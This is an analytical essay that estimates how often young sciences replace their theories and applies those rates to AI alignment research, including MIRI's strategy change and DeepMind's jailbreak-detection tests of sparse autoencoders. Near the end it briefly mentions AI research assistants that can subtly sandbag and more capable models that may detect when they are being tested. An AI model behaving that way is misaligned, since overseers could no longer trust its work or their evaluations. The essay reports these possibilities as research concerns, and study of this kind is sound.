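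Dufay's theory is even harder to date. Linda Hall Library's *Charles du Fay* (2020) says that it lasted 25 years and that nobody returned to it after 1760. But in 1759 Robert Symmer proposed two opposite electricities, and Heilbron, in *Symmer, Robert*, says that this theory had become dominant on the Continent by the end of the century. The two accounts are compatible if Symmer's theory was new, and Heilbron thinks it was, because Symmer's electricities counteract each other and Dufay's did not. A historian who classed both as a single "two fluids" theory would have to record that it was abandoned and later revived.

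Kuhn would not count Symmer's success as a replacement, because electricians soon agreed that no experiment could distinguish one fluid from two. Whewell, the nineteenth-century historian of science, says the two theories also gave the same mathematical results. Coulomb chose two fluids because the single-fluid theory required particles of matter to repel each other by the same law that governs their gravitational attraction, and he found this contradictory.

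Franklin's theory also changed. He thought that atmospheres of electrical fluid surrounded charged bodies, and he never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. *Franklin's Electrical Atmospheres* (1972) credits Franz Aepinus, not Franklin, with the theory that charges act on each other at a distance, published in 1759. According to EBSCO, Aepinus gave up the atmospheres to save the idea of a single fluid. This seems like a revision, but someone who thought the atmospheres were essential could call it another replacement.

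### Heredity from Darwin to Morgan

Darwin published his theory of heredity, pangenesis, in 1868. He supposed that every cell in the body sheds tiny particles called gemmules, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. In modern genetics, parents and children are alike because both develop from the same inherited material. Darwin never saw this kind of explanation as a serious possibility, even after his cousin Francis Galton proposed one. Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, treats this failure as strong evidence that scientists miss serious alternatives.

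Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, agree with Stanford about Darwin but deny that other biologists accepted pangenesis. The critic George Henry Lewes granted in 1868 that the theory tied many facts together, but complained that "all its elements are inferences". The botanist Federico Delpino objected that nobody had shown that gemmules exist, let alone that they multiply. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, however, pangenesis lost popularity in the 1890s, and biologists then replaced it with August Weismann's germ-plasm theory and later with chromosome theories. Novick and Scholl have the better evidence, since they quote what biologists wrote at the time. If they are right, Stanford's example shows that Darwin missed an alternative, but pangenesis should not count towards the rate at which accepted theories are replaced.

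In the 1880s, Weismann proposed that hereditary material passes from one generation's reproductive cells to the next without picking up changes from the body. Galton treated heredity as a statistical relation between generations. Under his ancestral law, two parents together contribute half of a child's heritage, the four grandparents a quarter, and so on. The law implied that traces of remote ancestors never quite vanish, so breeding a pure strain should be slow. Gregor Mendel's pea experiments implied that it could be fast, because when he bred from hybrids, the offspring came in a ratio of 1:2:1, with half of them hybrids again and a quarter pure for each of the original characters.

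Botanists took up Mendel's work in 1900, but Olby (1990), in *The Emergence of Genetics*, says that in the following decade many biologists believed in at least two kinds of heredity, Galton's and Mendel's. In Germany, many thought that Mendel's rules applied only to unimportant traits. Olby considers genetics established by 1913, after Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia had combined Mendel's rules with the study of chromosomes.

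Whether anyone had proposed the winning theory by 1868 depends on how we read Mendel's 1866 paper. If the paper contained that theory, the catch-all hypothesis was already false, even though Mueller Wille (2018) notes that, with some exceptions, the paper went unnoticed until 1900. This is a problem for a Bayesian, who in 1868 could only have given Mendel's theory a probability as part of the catch-all. But Olby doubts that Mendel had the modern theory in mind. Mendel wanted to know whether crossing species produces new ones, and he may never have thought of characters as depending on pairs of hereditary elements. If so, and if the right theory has to include genes, no one had proposed it by 1868.

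### Psychology from introspection to the cognitive turn

Psychologists usually divide the history of their subject in America into three periods. The first psychologists studied the mind by introspection, asking trained observers to report their own experience. From 1913, behaviourists wanted to study only the observable behaviour of people and animals. From the late 1950s, cognitive psychologists studied the mind again, now as something that processes information like a computer. If we date experimental psychology from Wilhelm Wundt's laboratory of 1879, the first period lasted 34 years and the second about 45.

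Leahey, in *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology*, rejects this story. After examining how contemporaries saw the two changes, he concludes that both were rapid but continuous, and that neither was a revolution. An article in The Psychologist adds that radical behaviourism has grown since the 1950s, in relative isolation from other approaches. Between 1979 and 1988, citations in leading journals rose for cognitive psychology but did not fall for behavioural psychology. Psychologists seem to have added a school without abandoning the old one.

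Many pioneers of cognitive psychology had read Kuhn and described their work as a revolution in Kuhn's sense. *The Psychologist* suggests that this story of revolution remains popular because many psychologists would like a unified paradigm. The usual count of two revolutions is therefore poor evidence for Kuhn's account, since the count comes partly from his book.

### Counting the three records

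The table lists the theories that a generous historian would count as abandoned. The dates are approximate.

| Theory | Held | What replaced it | Had anyone proposed the replacement at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dufay's two electricities | 1733 to 1745 or 1760 | Nollet's currents, then Franklin's fluid | No |
| Nollet's two currents | 1745 to 1752 or 1770 | Franklin's single fluid | No |
| Pangenesis | 1868 to 1890s | Germ plasm | No |
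| Galton's ancestral law | 1880s to 1900s | Mendel's rules | Yes, but hardly anyone had noticed |
| Germ plasm | 1880s to 1913 | Mendel's rules joined to chromosomes | Partly |
| Introspective psychology | 1879 to 1913 | Behaviourism | No |
| Behaviourism | 1913 to late 1950s | Cognitive psychology | No |

The three records cover 23, 45 and about 81 years, and together they contain seven replacements in about 149 years, or one every 21 years. Physicists changed their theory of light about once every 79 years between 1600 and 1915, so on this count young fields replaced their theories nearly four times as often. If the underlying rates were equal and the changes independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3 per cent of the time. However, historians like to study these three fields partly because so much happened in them, which makes the comparison unfair.

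A stricter count would include only theories that most of the field accepted. Going by Novick and Scholl, Olby and Leahey, that would probably leave only Nollet's. One replacement in 149 years is about half the rate for light, which reverses the conclusion. But electricians had an accepted theory for only seven of those years, and one replacement in seven years is a very high rate. One case is too little evidence to choose between these two rates.

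The last column of the table is more useful. In five of the seven cases, nobody had proposed the replacement when the old theory came in. In the other two, the only possible earlier proposal is Mendel's paper. The share of replacements that were new is therefore 71 per cent if we count his paper as proposing both replacements, and 100 per cent if we count it as proposing neither.

We can also avoid the problem of acceptance by asking whether anyone had proposed the eventual winner ten years after the field began. Nobody had in electricity or psychology, but Mendel had in heredity, if we read him generously. The right theory was then missing in two fields out of three, and Laplace's rule gives a 60 per cent chance that it is missing in a similar field at the same stage. If Mendel doesn't count, the chance is 80 per cent. These estimates assume that the winners were right, which is especially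 doubtful in psychology. They also count a theory as proposed only if someone had proposed it in full. Kuhn notes that the winner usually comes from one of the existing schools, as Franklin's theory came from the school that thought of electricity as a fluid. A young field may therefore contain the right approach well before anyone has the right theory.

### The fields we forget

All three records end with a theory that prevailed, because historians write about the origins of sciences that still exist. In the early nineteenth century, phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the shape of the skull, but their field eventually died out. A replacement rate counts only theories that scientists abandon for a rival, so it could leave out phrenology, even though its theories were worse than most of those in the table.

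Olby's history of genetics contains a closer comparison, eugenics. Galton named the field in 1883, and by the end of 1910 it had a laboratory at University College London and a record office at Cold Spring Harbor in New York. Anyone listing the young sciences of heredity at that time would have included both genetics and eugenics, but a historian who starts from today's university departments will find only genetics. This is survivorship bias among whole fields, and randomly sampling theories from the surviving fields cannot correct it.

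We may also forget young fields that had no long dispute over their foundations for historians to describe. Biochemistry avoided one because biochemists could use much of existing chemistry and biology from the start. Leaving out such fields makes young sciences look less reliable than they are.

To illustrate how much the missing fields could matter, suppose we add six hypothetical ones, three that dissolved without anyone proposing the right theory and three that inherited it from an older science.

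| Young fields in the reference class | Right theory missing after ten years | Estimate for the next field |
|---|---|---|
| The three records | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| With three that dissolved | 5 of 6 | 75% |
| With three that inherited their theory | 2 of 6 | 38% |
| With all six | 5 of 9 | 55% |

The last estimate is close to the first only because the two kinds of forgotten field happen to balance here. Nobody knows how many of each kind there have been. To find out, a historian could list the new societies, journals and university chairs of some past decade and trace what happened to every field, including those that disappeared.

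### Three ways to be young

Whether a field is young depends on how we measure its age. Counting years requires a starting date, which is often arbitrary. When William Bateson publicised the word "genetics" in 1906, the subject was six years old if it began with the revival of Mendel's work, and 38 if it began with pangenesis. Olby traces its roots to Greek theories of generation, which would make it more than two thousand years old.

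Counting papers measures a field's age roughly by the work done in it, which makes modern fields look old very quickly. Scientists in all fields had published only about 2 million articles by 1900, so a new field with 100,000 papers today has a far larger literature than the electricians of Franklin's time had. Counting tested predictions ranks fields by age in yet another order. Genetics aged fast by this measure because Mendel's successors could check his ratios in one species after another, while a field whose schools rarely make predictions that could fail may stay young for a century.

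The estimate for a field that is 25 years old and has published 100,000 papers depends on how its maturity is measured. If maturity is measured in years, the field belongs with the three records, where theories changed once every 21 years on the generous count. Its accepted theory then has a 61 per cent chance of being replaced within 20 years, if changes come at random (1 − e^(−20/21)). If maturity is measured in papers, the field belongs with long-established subjects such as the theory of light, and the chance is only 22 per cent (1 − e^(−20/79)). If the field has not yet made any successful predictions, it belongs with Kuhn's rival schools and may have no accepted theory for the calculation to apply to.

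The number of tested predictions seems a better measure of a field's age than years or papers, because tests expose false theories. Nollet's theory of electricity failed after seven years because it could not explain the Leyden jar, and more papers about effects it already explained would not have shown electricians that it was false. But historians have dates and can count papers, whereas nobody has counted the tests that early theories passed. Anyone estimating a rate of theory replacement for a young field such as AI alignment will therefore probably have to use years or papers.

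## Whether the rates transfer to AI alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The field has never had a series of accepted theories like the theories of light, so nobody can measure its replacement rate directly. Estimating a catch-all probability for an alignment question therefore means borrowing a rate from older sciences or counting something else in the field's short record.

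### A disputed label

Many alignment researchers call their field preparadigmatic in Kuhn's sense. They point out that the main lines of research have changed almost completely within a few years, and that researchers often have to explain their whole approach before they can discuss a result. Some expect their successors to discard most of what the field has produced.

Alignment researchers do not agree on what "alignment" means. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a survey of the field, mentions that Grietzer and Jha would drop the word because it covers six different problems, from preventing an AI takeover to making AI reasoning intelligible. Abram Demski, quoted by Arb Research, describes a decade in which research partners began with a common project and slowly drifted apart. More recently, Demski felt that a circle of close colleagues had "arrived at a shared space".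 This is agreement within one school, and Kuhn would expect to find that in a field that has no paradigm yet.

Other researchers think the label is overused, because Kuhn's account has little support beyond his own case studies and because making AI safe may be more like the Apollo programme than like finding a law of nature. Some of them still think the label suits interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, because its researchers have real systems to examine. The Apollo comparison matters more for estimating a rate, since an engineering project can succeed or fail without anyone replacing a theory.

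### Counting agendas

The best public record of the field is the annual survey that produced the 2024 review and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Both reviews list research agendas. According to the survey's *Methodology*, an agenda can span many papers and organisations, which may share similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological" about the agenda's leaders.

The 2024 edition has 47 entries, excluding a miscellaneous category of mostly organisations. The table is a new comparison of those entries with the 2025 edition.

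| What became of the 2024 entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Same or nearly the same heading in 2025 | 16 |
| New or broader heading | 17 |
| No heading of its own | 13 |
| Still active, but no public output | 1 |

Matching the entries takes judgement. "Sparse Autoencoders" became "Sparse Coding" with the same description, so that match is easy, but it is less clear whether a research group's work belongs under a broader heading. If entries are matched only by name, 31 of the 47 agendas (66 per cent) disappeared in a year, but matching them by content reduces this to 14 (30 per cent). The survey's "Graveyard" for work known to be inactive contained none of the 47 in 2025.

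New agendas are just as hard to count. Emergent misalignment, which studies how training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, is clearly a new agenda, and the 2025 edition describes it as one. But a single 2024 entry on evaluating models became eleven in 2025, mostly because the surveyors divided the subject more finely. The number of links grew from about 300 to about 800, partly because the surveyors searched harder. They describe their classification as specific to its year.

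An agenda may continue after the team working on it ends. The 2024 Graveyard includes the agent foundations work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but the 2025 edition lists agent foundations as an active agenda with ten outputs. The 2024 Graveyard also includes the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), one reader argues that this team's plan to build an automated alignment researcher ended with the team, but one of the surveyors replies that another group at OpenAI is continuing it.

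None of these counts is a replacement rate. An agenda is a plan of work, and researchers can abandon it because they run out of money, lose a leader or find something more urgent to do. To find out whether a theory failed, we have to look at why they changed course.

### MIRI changes its priorities

MIRI is one of the oldest organisations in the field. According to its own strategy update (MIRI 2024), it concentrated from 2013 on agent foundations, which seeks precise mathematical accounts of things like agency and rational decision. Between 2017 and 2020 it shifted to research that involved more engineering. It then spent several years considering its options before making policy and public communication its main concern.

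The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains this last change. MIRI's leaders had become "increasingly pessimistic" that humanity would solve the alignment problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. A member of MIRI's communications team, replying to a post by Roko (2024), wrote that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before".

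MIRI changed its priorities because its leaders had become more pessimistic about finishing the research before AI became dangerous. It had not found that a theory of agency was false, and nobody had replaced one with a better theory. The leaders' pessimism is weak evidence for the catch-all hypothesis, because people who thought they nearly had the right theory would probably have kept working on it. But we can't calculate a frequency from it, and the same pessimism would make sense if someone had already proposed the right approach and there was too little time to develop it.

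### Google DeepMind reassesses a method

The second shift is closer to a scientific failure. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, and each number may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each latent would correspond to one concept. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind once described its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

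In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported a practical test in which they tried to detect prompts from users who want to do harm, including prompts with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They compared these detectors with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations.

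The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single latent could not even fit the training examples. One using about twenty fitted them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team suspected that the autoencoders had seen too few real conversations, and further training on chat data closed about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder was losing relevant information.

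Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability, and moved to other work. They stressed that this result alone would not have persuaded them, and they were not committed to giving up the method. Other tests had also gone badly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could match autoencoders at tasks such as spotting poor-quality data. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results disappeared whenever the researchers found a strong method to compare them with. These studies share some authors with DeepMind's, so they are not fully independent of it. A separate group, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method on artificial data whose true features were known, and it recovered only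 9 per cent of them.

The experiments are strong evidence against the method, but they do not refute the theory behind it, that a model contains a definite set of basic concepts for the latents to match. Smith and colleagues think that current autoencoders are far from finding such a set, and that it is unclear whether one exists. The field has not abandoned the method either. The compact version of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 44 outputs for sparse coding that year and only three for pragmatic interpretability, which applies simple tools to concrete safety problems.

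DeepMind found that a method underperformed. Neither its shift nor MIRI's resembles Laudan's cases, because later research did not refute an accepted theory in either case. Even if we called DeepMind's result a replacement, it would not add to the catch-all rate, because linear probes were already in wide use.

### Reasons to borrow the older rates

One argument for using the rates from other young sciences is that alignment theories have passed few tests that could have refuted them. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model to check an autoencoder against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore had to create artificial data, and success or failure on that data may not carry over to real models.

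The systems that alignment researchers study also keep changing. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* warns that the safety properties of today's language models "are not set in stone", since developers used to train them with much less reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Light did not change between Fresnel's time and Maxwell's, but a theory of AI motivation could be right about one generation of models and wrong about the next. The older rates do not include this kind of failure, so they may be too low for alignment.

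The field also borrows many of its concepts, and borrowed concepts can be useful but still leave researchers without the right theory. Researchers describe models as deceiving or scheming, which are words for human behavior. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* reports the criticism that some of this work attributes too many human traits to models. Franklin likewise borrowed the idea of a fluid to explain electricity. The idea served him well, but physicists no longer think electricity is a fluid of the kind he described.

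### Reasons not to

Much alignment work does not need a true theory of how models represent concepts. Developers who remove dangerous material from training data can measure whether this works without knowing how the model stores knowledge. The linear probe detected harmful intent although nobody knew whether it was detecting one concept or a mixture of many. Smith and colleagues argue that even a rough approximation of what a model is doing might be enough to debug it or catch it deceiving its users. A catch-all probability of 70 per cent for theories of representation would therefore not mean that 70 per cent of safety methods will fail.

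Feedback can also be fast. DeepMind's team released a large collection of autoencoders in 2024 and had tested them against linear probes by the following year, whereas more than two thousand years passed before anyone could test Aristarchus's theory. But quick tests of present models may be weak evidence about more capable ones, especially if those models can detect when they are being tested.

The final objection is that alignment's own record is too small to correct a rate borrowed from other fields. Neither of the two shifts refuted a theory, so under Laplace's rule the next shift has a (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25 per cent, chance of doing so, with a 95 per cent range from about 1 to 71 per cent. The two shifts are also well-documented cases rather than a random sample.

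The objection about engineering limits how far the rates transfer to alignment, but doesn't rule out using them. A rate from young sciences is weak evidence about whether a safety technique will work, but it may still be relevant to the question of why a model behaves as it does.

### When AI systems do the research

The generous count from electricity, heredity and psychology came to one replacement every 21 years. Applying that rate to AI alignment assumes that a year of research today is like a year of research then, which was doubtful even before AI systems contributed much. The survey's *Methodology* puts the growth of alignment research at around 20 per cent a year, doubling every 3.8 years, while science as a whole has taken 15 to 20 years to double. If the amount of work has grown at that rate throughout, half of all alignment research is less than four years old.

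By late 2026, AI systems were also doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Suppose they multiply the amount of alignment research done each year by ten. A theory's chance of being replaced in the next two years then depends on what drives replacement.

| What drives replacement | Equivalent time at the old pace | Chance of replacement in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 2 years | 9% |
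| Tests, if AI only doubles their number | 4 years | 17% |
| All research, ten times as much | 20 years | 61% |

The middle row may be the most realistic, because AI systems can write papers faster than anyone can build new models to test the theories on. Some of the extra papers may not test anything, and some may add to the false positives that *Phantom Evidence* describes. The 2025 survey includes a paper by Gasteiger and colleagues whose title says that automated researchers "can subtly sandbag", or deliberately do poor work. People who use AI to keep records can also let errors through. One commenter found an entry in the survey with apparently invented titles, one of them with a placeholder link.

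Faster replacement would mean that researchers find false theories sooner, not that more of today's theories are false. The catch-all probability could even fall if AI systems propose many more explanations for each result, because the right one is more likely to be among them. That benefit will be smaller if the systems learned from the same literature and tend to overlook the same possibilities. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so alignment forecasters should state how much research and testing they assume, as well as how many years.

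### A range for one question

In DeepMind's result, training on chat data closed about half of the gap between the autoencoders and the linear probe. We could try this method on the question of whether researchers have already proposed the true explanation of the other half.

Smith and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the model may not represent harmful intent as one basic concept, in which case the autoencoder is working properly and the probe is combining many concepts. The second is that the model does have the concept but the autoencoder is bad at learning it. They describe known flaws that might explain this, such as feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate in some cases because a more specific latent activates instead. They add that there could be "any number of hypotheses".

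If we ask only whether the model has such a concept, the answer is either yes or no, so the probability that the right answer has not been proposed is zero. That probability is worth estimating only if an explanation has to name a testable mechanism. No explanation has been generally accepted, so we can't multiply a failure rate for accepted explanations by the share of replacements that were new. We have to estimate directly how often the right answer is missing from those proposed.

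Let w be the probability that the answer belongs to a basic theory of how models represent concepts, instead of being an ordinary fault in the autoencoder or its training. Let m be the chance that nobody has proposed the answer in the first case, and n the chance in the second. Then

P(catch-all) = wm + (1 − w)n

| Assumption | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| w, the answer needs a basic theory | 30% | 70% | Judgement: the team suggested one explanation of each kind |
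| m, nobody has proposed that theory | 60% | 80% | Three young sciences, ten years after they began |
| n, nobody has proposed the ordinary fault | 5% | 20% | Judgement: most overturned medical findings gave way to a known possibility |
| Catch-all probability | 22% | 62% | The formula |

The values of m assume that alignment today is at about the same stage as those three sciences were after ten years. That is reasonable if we measure progress in years and date the field from around 2013, when MIRI turned to agent foundations, but not if we measure it by the number of papers. The largest source of disagreement is w. With the other two assumptions at their midpoints, raising w from its low value to its high value raises the result from 30 to 53 per cent, while m and n each change it by at most ten percentage points.

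Three sciences are also a very small sample. If the right theory was missing in two of them, chance alone allows m to be anywhere from about 19 to 93 per cent, which widens the final range to 9 to 71 per cent. A careful user could defend any figure in the narrower range of 22 to 62 per cent, while admitting that the data do not exclude the wider one. Assigning the catch-all a probability of 1 per cent, or of 95 per cent, would require evidence about this particular failure that nobody has yet produced.

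Researchers could replace some of these guesses with measurements. They could plant known faults in models, ask teams who have not been told about them to list possible causes, and count how often the true cause is missing from the lists. This would probably underestimate the rate for natural failures, because somebody had to think of every planted fault.
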